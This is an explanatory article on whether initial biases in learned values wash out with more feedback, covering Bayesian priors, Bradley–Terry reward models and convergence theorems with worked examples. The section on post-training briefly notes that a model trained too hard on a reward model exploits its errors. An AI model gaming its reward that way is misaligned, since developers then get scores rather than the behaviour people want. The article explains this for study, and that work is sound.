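# Which initial biases in learned values fade with more data and which persist

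## What it means for a bias in learned values to fade

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what people want from evidence, such as ratings or choices between answers, instead of following an objective that a programmer has written out in full. A statistical learner starts with probabilities over what people might want. A neural network starts with weights, numbers set by earlier training, that already favour some answers over others. An initial bias is a leaning in what a learner values that predates the data in question. It fades, or washes out, if its influence on the learned result shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

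### Two learners and a thousand ratings

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to learn how much people like candid answers, such as one that tells a user their business plan has a flaw. Raters mark each candid answer "approve" or "disapprove", and they approve 70% of the time. The assistant has to estimate the approval rate, θ. Every value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis.

The prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to the hypotheses before it sees the data. A common choice for a rate is the Beta distribution, a family of curves with two settings, a and b:

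p(θ) ∝ θ^(a−1) · (1−θ)^(b−1)

The mean of a Beta(a,b) prior is a/(a+b). One learner starts with Beta(2,8), whose mean is 0.2, and so leans against candour, while another starts with Beta(8,2), whose mean is 0.8. Both priors have the whole range from 0 to 1 as their support, which means they give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every value in that range.

The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. For a particular sequence of n ratings with k approvals it is

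p(data | θ) = θ^k · (1−θ)^(n−k)

The posterior is the set of probabilities after Bayes' rule has taken the data into account:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) · p(θ) / p(data)

Dividing by p(data) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(a+k, b+n−k), with mean (a+k)/(a+b+n). The prior therefore works like a + b earlier ratings, a of them approvals and b of them disapprovals. *Posterior mean* (2026) calls this sum the "effective sample size", which is ten for both learners here.

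If exactly 70% of the ratings are approvals, the estimates run as follows.

| Ratings (n) | Start Beta(2,8) | Start Beta(8,2) | Gap | Weight of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.055 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.006 | 1% |

The last column comes from writing the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight 10/(10+n), and the observed rate, with weight n/(10+n). Since the two prior means are 0.6 apart, the gap between the learners is 0.6 × 10/(10+n), or 6/(10+n). The ten imaginary ratings stay in the average, but their share of it shrinks as real ratings are added.

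The online textbook Bayes Rules!, in its chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, applies the same arithmetic to real data on the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, which requires a film to have two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. About 46% of films passed in both a sample of 13 and a sample of 99. An analyst who starts from a Beta(14,1) prior, and so expects about 93% of films to pass, estimates 71% after seeing 13 films and 53% after seeing 99.

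Whether a bias has faded depends on how the estimate will be used, because even a small remaining difference can change behavior. If the assistant gives candid answers only when its estimate is above 0.70, the two learners still behave differently after a thousand ratings. One has an estimate of 0.695 and the other 0.701, so only the second gives candid answers.

The data win in this example because hypotheses near 0.7 keep predicting the ratings better than the others do. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures by how much. It is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true distribution P over another distribution Q, per observation:

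D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x)/Q(x)]

With natural logarithms, the true rate of 0.7 has an advantage of about 0.58 per rating over the hypothesis θ = 0.2, but only about 0.028 over θ = 0.8. After 100 typical ratings, the data favour 0.7 over 0.2 by a factor of about e^58, a number with 26 digits, but over 0.8 by a factor of only about 17. A mistaken hypothesis can therefore remain plausible for quite a while if it predicts nearly the same ratings as the true one. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same ratings, the divergence between them is zero and no number of ratings will separate them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when different values of it would produce different data.

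### From ratings to reward models

Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then fit a reward model, a model that learns to score answers as people would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer on top, so that for each prompt and answer it outputs a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

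P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the weights to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If raters pick a candid answer over a flattering one 70% of the time, this loss is lowest when the candid answer scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change the predicted probability of either choice.

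Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the expected loss in this procedure is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between people's true choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs of answers according to how often people compare them. Pairs that nobody compares have no weight in that average. The reward model still scores those answers, but the scores depend on how the network generalises, which its starting weights affect.

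A reward model's initial bias is in the weights of the language model it is built on. Nothing in the loss corresponds to a prior like Beta(2,8), and there is no a + b to measure the bias's strength. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models had inherited biases from their base models, and that these biases shrank with training but did not always disappear.

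### Where a language model's starting point comes from

A language model is trained in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected mix of text. Post-training then trains the model on instructions, preferences and rewards.

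Pretraining, the first stage, is by far the largest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, lists 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1.9 trillion of midtraining for the largest model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers another open family, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, followed by a stage that increases how much text the model can handle at once.

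Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns from comparisons or a reward model; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The order of these stages varies. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers started with reinforcement learning, training a separate copy for each of five domains, then merged the copies and finished with SFT.

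In the reinforcement-learning steps developers commonly maximise

average reward − β · D(new model ‖ reference policy)

A policy is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs. The reference policy is the earlier model, and the penalty discourages the new model from differing from it. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference policy. Developers keep the models close because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to raise its reward scores exploits the reward model's errors.

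*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's initial leaning its "alignment prior", meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it shows before post-training when a prompt asks it to play a role such as an AI assistant. The word "prior" is partly an analogy, because nobody wrote these probabilities down and researchers have to estimate them by asking the model questions and counting its answers.

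Whether a bias counts as "initial" therefore depends on which data is being considered. A habit learned in midtraining is a result of the midtraining text, but it is an initial bias with respect to post-training. The order of the data doesn't matter for the Beta learner, because its posterior depends only on the totals. Order can matter for a network that learns from one dataset after another.

### A leaning, an error and a limit

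People use the word "bias" for at least three problems in learned values, and more data cures only one of them with any regularity.

The two learners in the table differ because of a bias in the prior. This bias precedes the ratings, and under the right conditions the ratings outweigh it.

More data from the same source does not correct a systematic error in that data. Suppose the assistant's future users approve of only 55% of candid answers, while the paid raters approve of 70%. After a thousand ratings, both learners are within 0.01 of the raters' figure and about 0.15 away from the users' figure. The learner with the leaning against candour is closer to the users' figure after ten ratings, when its estimate is 0.45, than after a thousand. Its estimate passes 0.55 at around the 23rd rating and continues towards 0.70. Further ratings from the same raters increase both learners' confidence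 in the wrong figure.

Errors can also come from a limit on what the model can express. Suppose the raters approve of candour 90% of the time when the question is about facts and 50% of the time when it is about their own work, and the two sorts of question are equally common. A learner with a single θ for all candid answers will settle on 0.70, which is wrong for both sorts, and its prior does not cause the error. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no hypothesis in it matches the process that produced the data.

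Reward models have limits of this kind too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are never circular and that differences between annotators have no effect, and notes that real data often violate such assumptions. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30, no set of three scores can reproduce those preferences. When people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50–50 for every pair, however many comparisons they make.

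The three can occur together and may produce similar behavior. An assistant that flatters too much might have picked up the habit in pretraining, learned it correctly from raters who reward flattery, or been trained with a reward model that cannot distinguish warmth from flattery. Collecting more of the same comparisons is a sensible response to the first cause but does little about the other two.

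### Coming to agree and coming to be right

Two learners with different starts may come to agree, and they may come to be right. These are separate achievements. In the Beta example the number of approvals cancels out of the gap:

(8+k)/(10+n) − (2+k)/(10+n) = 6/(10+n)

The learners draw together at this rate whatever the ratings are. They would do so if the raters clicked at random.

The merging-of-opinions theorems, which go back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, concern agreement between learners who start with different priors. According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, the theorems require that the two priors give probability zero to the same events. Both learners are then certain that their posteriors will merge as shared evidence accumulates. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that, despite the learners' certainty, the merging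 might not happen or might take too long to be useful. Without the required condition, Nielsen and Stewart found in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ideally rational agents can drift further apart even with an infinite stream of shared evidence.

Reaching the truth is a stronger requirement than reaching agreement. Two learners who both reach the truth will agree, but they can also agree on a mistake, as the two who matched the paid raters did. The encyclopedia calls a prior "self-corrective" if, whichever hypothesis under consideration is true, its posterior probability would eventually become high and stay high if evidence kept accumulating.

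Whether two models agree is much easier to check than whether they are correct. A developer can train them from different starting points on the same comparisons and measure how far apart they end up. If a gap remains, that is good evidence that an initial bias has not faded. Agreement is weaker evidence that bias has faded, because this test cannot reveal a bias that both models started with. For example, two learners that both began at Beta(2,8) would agree perfectly from the first rating to the last. To find out whether the models are correct, the developer needs a standard other than the training data, such as the judgement of the people the system is meant to serve.

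Several questions help in judging whether a particular bias will fade. Do the starting beliefs give the right value any probability? How much data would outweigh them? Could the feedback ever distinguish the biased value from the right one? Is the space of possible values so large that the usual guarantees no longer hold? Is the assumed model of how people give feedback wrong? Does the learner's own behaviour determine what data it gets? Does the training method keep the learned values close to their starting point? If researchers have checked for the bias in a reward model, or after each stage of a language model's training, was it still there?

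## Check that the starting beliefs leave room for correction

A learner that starts out giving the right value zero probability will not find it, no matter how much feedback people give. A simple convergence result that Leonard Savage published in 1954 shows why.

Savage's learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each makes different predictions, and under each the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This covers a learner who thinks the order of the ratings carries no information. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, and Bruno de Finetti had shown that an infinite exchangeable series of yes-or-no ratings is equivalent to independent ratings at a fixed but unknown rate. If every hypothesis starts with a positive probability, the learner's probability for the true one approaches 1, with probability 1.

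To see why, compare the true hypothesis A with a rival B on a logarithmic scale:

log [p(A | data) / p(B | data)] = log [p(A) / p(B)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ | A) / p(xᵢ | B)]

Each term in the sum averages D(A‖B), the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is positive because the predictions differ. The sum therefore grows without limit while the starting term stays fixed, so the sum eventually outweighs any finite starting term. But if p(A) is zero, the starting term is minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can offset it.

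### A value with probability zero

Suppose the assistant learning how often raters approve of candid answers considers only three approval rates: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The true rate is 0.7. A closed learner splits its belief evenly between 0.2 and 0.5 and assigns zero probability to 0.7. An open learner assigns 0.7 a probability of one in a million and splits the rest between the other two. If exactly 70% of the ratings are approvals, the two learners' probabilities change as follows.

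| Ratings | Closed learner, rate 0.5 | Closed learner, rate 0.7 | Open learner, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.99999 |

After 100 ratings, the data are about 3,700 times more probable under 0.7 than under 0.5, but the closed learner still gives 0.7 zero probability because it started at zero. It has become almost certain of 0.5, the better-fitting of the two rates it allows. A developer who looked only at its posterior would see a confident, stable answer and no sign that it was wrong.

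A starting probability of one in a million was enough for the open learner. A learner can also give some probability to every hypothesis on an infinite list, as long as the list is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, it can give the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, halving each time, so that the total is one.

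A prior over a continuous range can't give every exact value positive probability, but it can give positive probability to every interval around each value. The Beta(2,8) prior does this, so the learner's estimate still converges to 0.7 even though the prior gives exactly 0.7, like every other single number, a probability of zero. If the prior is instead flat from 0 to 0.6 and zero above that, small intervals around 0.7 have zero probability. After 1,000 ratings with 70% approvals, a learner with that prior estimates about 0.598, and more ratings can't move its estimate above 0.6.

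Statisticians call a prior consistent at a value if, when that value is the true one, the posterior concentrates around it with probability one as data accumulate. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) reports David Freedman's 1963 result that, when observations are independent and have finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at a value exactly when that value is in its support. So for a learner that directly estimates the chances of approve and disapprove, checking the support is enough to tell whether the prior is consistent at a given value. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the value must still be in the support, but this no longer guarantees consistency.

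### Doob's theorem and the set it leaves out

Joseph Doob proved a much more general result in 1949. It covers almost any space of hypotheses, but the meaning of "probability one" limits what it guarantees.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the theorem's full conditions. The observations must be independent draws from the distribution that the true value θ implies, θ must be identifiable, and, as a technical requirement, the probability of each event must be a measurable function of θ. If these conditions hold and θ is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, then with probability one the posterior concentrates around θ, and the learner's estimate of any quantity that depends on θ and has a finite average converges to the true figure.

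The proof relies on the idea of a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A Bayesian's estimates have this property because a learner that expected its estimate to rise or fall on average should already have changed it. For example, the learner with the Beta(2,8) prior estimates the approval rate at 0.2, so it expects an approval with probability 0.2 and a disapproval with probability 0.8. An approval would raise its estimate to 3/11, and a disapproval would lower it to 2/11. The expected new estimate is 0.2 × 3/11 + 0.8 × 2/11, which equals 0.2.

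A martingale that stays between fixed limits cannot keep swinging forever. Suppose a trader could buy and sell at the learner's current estimate, buying whenever it is below 0.3 and selling when it next rises above 0.6. Each round trip earns at least 0.3, and the most the trader can lose on a last, unsold purchase is 0.3. No trading rule makes an expected profit on a martingale, so the expected number of round trips is at most one, however long the trading goes on. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, with a different limit on the expected number of round trips, so endless swings have probability zero and the estimate must settle.

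We still have to show that the learner's estimates settle on the true θ. An infinite series of observations determines the long-run frequency of every outcome, and so the distribution behind the data. Identifiability means that only one θ produces that distribution, so the full data determine θ. The learner's estimates converge to the estimate it would make with all the data, which is the true θ. Most of Miller's paper is devoted to one step of this argument, showing that the map from infinite data to θ is measurable.

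Every probability in that argument came from the learner's prior. Stated without assuming the prior is right, Doob's theorem is that the posterior is consistent at every value in some set to which the prior gives probability one. The theorem guarantees nothing for values outside that set. Miller repeats a standard complaint that a prior with all its weight on one value satisfies the theorem, but its posterior is inconsistent if any other value is the true one. The flat prior that stops at 0.6 also satisfies the theorem.

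On this reading, a small positive probability is enough for any hypothesis on a countable list. The excluded set has probability zero, so it cannot contain a hypothesis with positive probability. If the learner gives every hypothesis on the list some probability, the excluded set is empty. Miller points out that for a model with finitely many continuous parameters, a prior whose density is positive everywhere confines any failures to a set of zero volume, though the theorem cannot show that any particular value lies outside that set. In infinite-dimensional models, the set of failures can be very large, even for a prior that looks sensible.

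### When two learners' forecasts merge

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging opinions gives a precise limit on how far apart two learners' starting beliefs may be. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two learners assign to events in an endless sequence of ratings. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with P-probability zero also has Q-probability zero. In that case, Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* describes Q as "at least as dogmatic" as P, because Q rules out everything that P does and may rule out more.

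The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and both learners see the same data, their forecasts merge with Q-probability one. Merging is a strong form of agreement, in which the total variation distance between the forecasts shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the two learners' probabilities, over all events in the rest of the sequence. Stewart and Nielsen explain in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved that absolute continuity is also necessary for merging.

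This argument again uses a martingale under P, namely the probability that Q gave to the data so far divided by the probability that P gave to it. This ratio therefore converges, and with Q-probability one its limit is neither zero nor infinite. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, each new rating must have nearly the same probability under P as under Q, because a difference between them would change the ratio.

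QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior watching 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The total variation distance between their beliefs falls from 0.99 to 0.23. By then, their predicted chances of heads on the next flip differ by only about 0.01, so most of the remaining disagreement is about long-run patterns.

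The theorem does not cover this simulation because both learners give probability zero to an event that is certain under the coin's true probabilities, that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65. They do so because each spreads its belief over a continuum of rates. The two learners still merge with each other, for other reasons, and their forecasts for the next flip converge to 0.65. But their forecasts for the entire future never merge with the truth, and the distance stays at 1 because of that one event. To satisfy the theorem, a learner would have to give the exact rate a positive probability of its own. Someone who only needs to predict the next thousand ratings can ignore this, but it shows that "merging" doesn't simply mean getting the answer right.

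These results also assume that the learners treat each observation as certain. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) drops this assumption. If uncertain evidence fixes the same new probabilities for both learners, whatever they believed before, their opinions still merge under suitable conditions. But rational learners can continue to disagree indefinitely if the evidence only shifts each learner's probabilities from their earlier values.

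### Shared evidence that drives learners apart

Nielsen and Stewart worked out how often two learners should expect the same evidence to push them apart when absolute continuity fails. Suppose that any finite set of observations P considers possible, Q considers possible too, and that the evidence would eventually settle every question. By a standard theorem of measure theory, the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, P always splits into two parts,

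P = δ · Pᵃ + (1 − δ) · Pˢ

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is certain of some event that Q gives probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart used this split to prove that P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarising, which means that the total variation distance climbs to its maximum of 1. Every other outcome, such as settling at a distance of 0.6, has probability zero.

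In the candour example, suppose the questions alternate between matters of fact and the rater's own work. One learner assumes a single approval rate for all candid answers and starts with a flat prior over it. The other gives 80% of its belief to that same model and 20% to the hypothesis that raters always approve of candour about facts and never approve of it about their own work. Here δ is 0.8. If the ratings strictly alternate, the second learner is 99.9% sure of the pattern after ten of them and from then on predicts nearly every rating correctly. The first learner keeps forecasting something close to 50%, however many ratings it sees.

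The first learner gave every finite run of ratings a positive probability, including every alternating run, and ruled out only the endless alternating sequence. A learner can therefore exclude the truth without ever seeing an observation to which it had given zero probability.

Some of this polarisation is harmless. Two learners polarise by this measure if the rate is 0.7 and one starts with a little probability on exactly that value, while the other spreads all its probability smoothly over the possible rates. But they disagree only about whether the long-run rate is exactly 0.7 or too close to 0.7 for anyone to measure the difference.

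With finite data, learners can polarise without giving anything a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with a fair coin and an unrelated claim G, to which one learner gives a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both give a probability of 0.5 to the statement "the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false". Once both see the coin land heads, the statement is true exactly when G is, so one learner's probability for it drops to 0.1 and the other's rises to 0.9. One shared observation moved them from complete agreement about the statement to 0.8 apart, because they treated it as evidence in opposite directions. Further evidence about G could bring them back together. If they had started at 0 and 1, the split would be permanent.

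Nielsen and Stewart think one cannot simply require learners to be absolutely continuous with respect to each other. In large spaces of possibilities, there is no one prior with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous, so one would need an independent reason to favour a particular reference point. The condition is also a poor measure of how close learners' beliefs are, since it allows them to assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 to the same event but not zero and one in a million.

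### Belot's charge of immodesty

Clark Glymour and John Earman had already objected that the convergence theorems show only that Bayesians expect to succeed, which doesn't guarantee that they will. Gordon Belot went further and argued that this expectation is a defect, because Bayesian learners have to be certain of success even on problems designed to defeat them.

Belot's problems concern endless sequences of zeros and ones that a learner sees one digit at a time. Suppose each digit records an approval or a disapproval, and the question is whether the ratings will eventually stop changing. Any finite record is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a learner open-minded on such a question if, whatever it has seen, some further data would bring its probability for "yes" to at least one half and other data would bring it below one half.

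One learner of this kind puts half its initial probability on fair coin flips and spreads the rest over a list of all sequences that eventually become constant. During a long run of approvals, each new approval halves the weight of the coin-flip hypothesis, while the listed sequence with only approvals from then on keeps its weight, so the probability of "yes" rises. If the ratings are then chosen to contradict whichever listed sequence is currently most probable, the probability of "yes" falls again. Someone who keeps alternating between these two kinds of ratings can make the learner switch its answer forever.

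Belot proved that the sequences that defeat an open-minded learner are typical, in a sense taken from topology. The definition can be illustrated by a game in which two players take turns adding a block of ratings, of any length, to a growing sequence. A set of sequences counts as typical if the second player can make the resulting sequence fall in the set whatever the first player does. To produce a sequence that defeats the learner, the second player only has to push the learner's probability up and then down on every turn. Yet the learner gives the whole set of these sequences a probability of zero.

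Belot acknowledges that other methods do no better on these questions, but he objects that a Bayesian cannot adopt a prior as the best available and also think it has some chance of failing. He considers two ways to avoid this problem and rejects both. Dismissing the troublesome sequences as far-fetched sceptical scenarios seems wrong to him, because observation would eventually rule out every false one. Forbidding open-minded priors seems no better to him, because someone watching a physical system that may be chaotic has good reason never to decide permanently whether its behaviour is periodic.

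Several of the replies criticize the use of topology. Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) surveys them, including the view that topological size has no bearing on probability. The game above supports that view. On every turn, the second player can add enough approvals to bring the share of approvals close to 1, then enough disapprovals to bring it close to 0. Typical sequences in Belot's sense therefore have no long-run approval rate. A learner who treated typical sequences as probable would have to expect that raters' approval rates never settle.

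Adam Elga accepted that humility should be permissible, and to allow it he gave up the axiom of countable additivity. This axiom of standard probability says that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. If additivity is required only for finite lists, the convergence theorem can fail, and a coherent learner may doubt that it will reach the truth. But the failures include cases, described in *Deceptive Credences* (2020), where a learner's probabilities approach certainty in a false hypothesis and it cannot tell this from becoming certain of a true one. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, found that merging can fail too. Without countable additivity, two learners can satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition and still disagree for ever, because their opinions may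 match on every finite record and differ only about the infinite one.

Brian Weatherson proposed letting learners have imprecise probabilities, which also escape the guarantee. Huttegger has tried to keep the standard axioms. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argued that the worry mostly goes away if convergence is read as a claim about arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, he added infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the theory. Convergence then fails with more than infinitesimal probability for exactly those hypotheses that the learner expects to lie beyond the reach of finite evidence, so a Bayesian can be modest about them.

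Huttegger's finite reading seems right for learned values. A developer wants to know how people will judge the next thousand or million answers, so it hardly matters whether their verdicts stay constant forever after some unknown point. The older objection from Glymour and Earman is more serious in practice, because the learner whose prior stopped at 0.6 was also certain that it would find the truth.

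### What a developer can check

The developer can start with what the learner excludes outright. Some exclusions are visible in the set-up, such as a cap on a parameter, a list of candidate values, or a single rate where people's judgements depend on the context. An estimate at the edge of its permitted range, like the 0.598 above, is a good sign that the truth lies outside that range. Other exclusions are harder to detect, and a simulation is more useful for those. The developer simulates raters who hold the value in question and trains the learner on their feedback. If the learner's predictions approach the simulated raters' judgements as the feedback grows, the learner can probably learn the value. If the predictions level off somewhere else, more real feedback of the same kind is unlikely to help.

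Where the learner has an explicit prior, there is a cheap repair. Mix in a small share of a broader model:

new prior = 0.99 × old prior + 0.01 × broader prior

If the mixture gives an event probability zero, so do both of its parts, which makes both parts absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. Zaffora Blando uses this as an example. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, anyone who holds the broader prior is then certain that the forecasts of a learner using the mixture will merge with their own. In the alternating-ratings case, putting 1% on the pattern would have been enough to correct the single-rate learner. Someone still has to think of a broader model that contains the truth or something close to it.

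The value of each guarantee depends on whose probability "almost surely" refers to. In Doob's theorem it is the learner's own, so the guarantee is only as good as the prior. In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem it is Q's, so the guarantee matters most when Q is the process that actually generates the feedback. Freedman's result is the most useful of the three for simple ratings because it gives a guarantee for each value in the support, assuming that value is the true one.

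There is little hope of removing the qualification altogether. Nielsen proved in *Essays on Learning and Induction* that a Bayesian's probabilities converge surely, not just almost surely, only if the propositions it learns never become arbitrarily improbable under its prior. A learner that sees an endless series of ratings it cannot predict quickly violates that condition. Even for a fair coin, the exact record of the first hundred flips had a probability of less than one in 10³⁰.

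## Estimate how much data it takes to outweigh the starting bias

If the right value is in the learner's support, the next question is how many observations the learner needs to get near it. For models with a fixed, finite number of unknowns, simple arithmetic usually gives a good estimate.

### One weight with a normal prior

Suppose a reward model scores answers partly on candour, and the only unknown is the weight w on candour. Each comparison is between two answers that are alike except that only one is candid. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the candid answer with probability σ(w). The raters' true weight is 0.5, so they pick it about 62% of the time. The learner starts with a normal prior with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so its initial best guess is that they pick it about 38% of the time.

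The strength of a normal prior is its precision, which is one divided by the variance, here 1/0.5² = 4. The matching quantity for data is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an observation is expected to distinguish the true value from values close to it. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it for a Bradley–Terry comparison as

(difference in the feature)² × p(1−p)

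where p is the probability that the rater picks the first answer. Here the difference is 1 and p is fairly close to one half, so each comparison carries about 0.25 units of information.

Precision and information add up. After n comparisons the total is about 4 + n/4, and the learner's estimate is approximately a weighted average of the prior mean and the weight that best fits the comparisons. The prior's share of that average is

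4/(4 + n/4) = 16/(16 + n)

so this prior counts for as much as 16 comparisons. In the table, the prior's pull is its share multiplied by the distance between the prior mean and the true weight, which is 1. The random error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the raters made n fresh comparisons.

| Comparisons (n) | Prior's share | Prior's pull | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
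| 16 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 144 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,584 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Like the gap between the two Beta learners, the pull of the starting bias eventually shrinks as 1/n. Random error also shrinks, because independent errors partly cancel, but only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The pull is larger than the random error below 64 comparisons, but by 1,584 the random error is about five times larger.

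### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The same thing happens in any sufficiently regular model. The result carries the names of Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises, who worked on it in 1917 and 1931, though *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) traces the idea to Laplace in 1810 and credits Doob with the first formal proof. Requadt, Li and Munk (2025), in *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions*, state the modern version. The observations are independent draws from one distribution in the model, the one with parameter θ₀, where θ₀ is a finite list of numbers. The theorem also needs the following:

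- θ₀ lies in the interior of the range of allowed values, not on its edge.
- The model's probabilities change smoothly as θ moves away from θ₀. The exact condition, differentiability in quadratic mean, is that the square root of the probability density has a good linear approximation on average.
- The Fisher information matrix at θ₀ is nonsingular, so a small change to θ in any direction changes the predictions.
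- For any chosen distance, there are statistical tests that separate θ₀ from all values further away than that, with error rates that go to zero as the data grow.
- The prior has a density that is continuous near θ₀ and positive at θ₀.

The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The covariance of this normal distribution is I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information matrix for one observation and n is the number of observations. The total variation distance between the posterior and this normal distribution goes to zero in probability.

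The prior does not appear in that limit. With n observations, nearly all the posterior probability lies in a region whose width is of order 1/√n. A continuous prior density is almost constant across such a narrow region, so it weights all the plausible values nearly equally. For a single parameter, the slight slope that remains moves the estimate by roughly the slope of the log prior divided by nI, so the prior's pull shrinks as 1/n. The learner in the last section whose flat prior stopped at 0.6 fails the final condition because its prior density is zero at the true rate of 0.7.

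For the weaker goal of consistency, Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, argue that identifiability is the fundamental requirement and that the classical smoothness conditions are stricter than necessary. They also require that no sequence of parameter values away from the truth has distributions that approach the true one. A model violates this only if its densities oscillate faster and faster around the true density, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A developer with a finite-dimensional model should therefore worry more about whether the data can distinguish between parameter values than about smoothness.

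A theorem about the limit doesn't tell anyone whether 500 observations are enough. Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015), in *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact*, proved bounds for fixed sample sizes in models with one parameter. For normal data with variance σ² and a normal prior with mean μ and variance δ², the distance between the posterior and the one that the data alone would give is at least

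σ²/(nδ² + σ²) × |x̄ − μ|

where x̄ is the average of the data. It exceeds this by at most a term that shrinks faster than 1/n. An observation with 0.25 units of information corresponds to σ² = 4, and with δ = 0.5 the fraction becomes 4/(4 + n/4), the share in the candour example.

### What a prior is worth

Statisticians who design clinical trials often need to express a prior's strength as a number of patients. To calculate this number, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, divide the prior's information by the Fisher information of one observation and average this ratio over the prior. For a Beta(a,b) prior with a and b above 1, the average is a + b, which is the number of imaginary ratings used earlier.

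They propose a check for any such method: after N more observations, the expected worth of the posterior should equal the worth of the prior plus N. Several established methods fail it. One example is a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, which is like a normal prior but gives extreme values more probability. Older methods count it as either 33 or 133 observations. The method that passes the check gives 67, and a normal prior of the same scale would count as 100.

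The shape of the prior matters most when the learner starts far from the truth. A normal prior pulls the estimate toward its centre harder the further away the data are, but the pull of a Student-t prior eventually weakens with distance. With plenty of data and a true candour weight 3 above the prior's centre, a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 would pull the estimate only about a tenth as hard as the normal prior.

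A strong prior can also have little effect. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, separate the information in a prior from its effect on a particular dataset, and find that the effect can vary a great deal from one dataset to another. A prior worth 1,000 observations hardly moves the estimate if its mean is already right. For a normal prior worth n₀ observations that starts a distance d from the truth, the data needed to bring the pull down to a tolerance t are

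n = n₀ × (d/t − 1)

The candour learner needs 304 comparisons to reduce the pull of its starting bias to 0.05. If it had started 3 away from the value the data supports, instead of 1, it would need 944.

### Count the comparisons that bear on the bias

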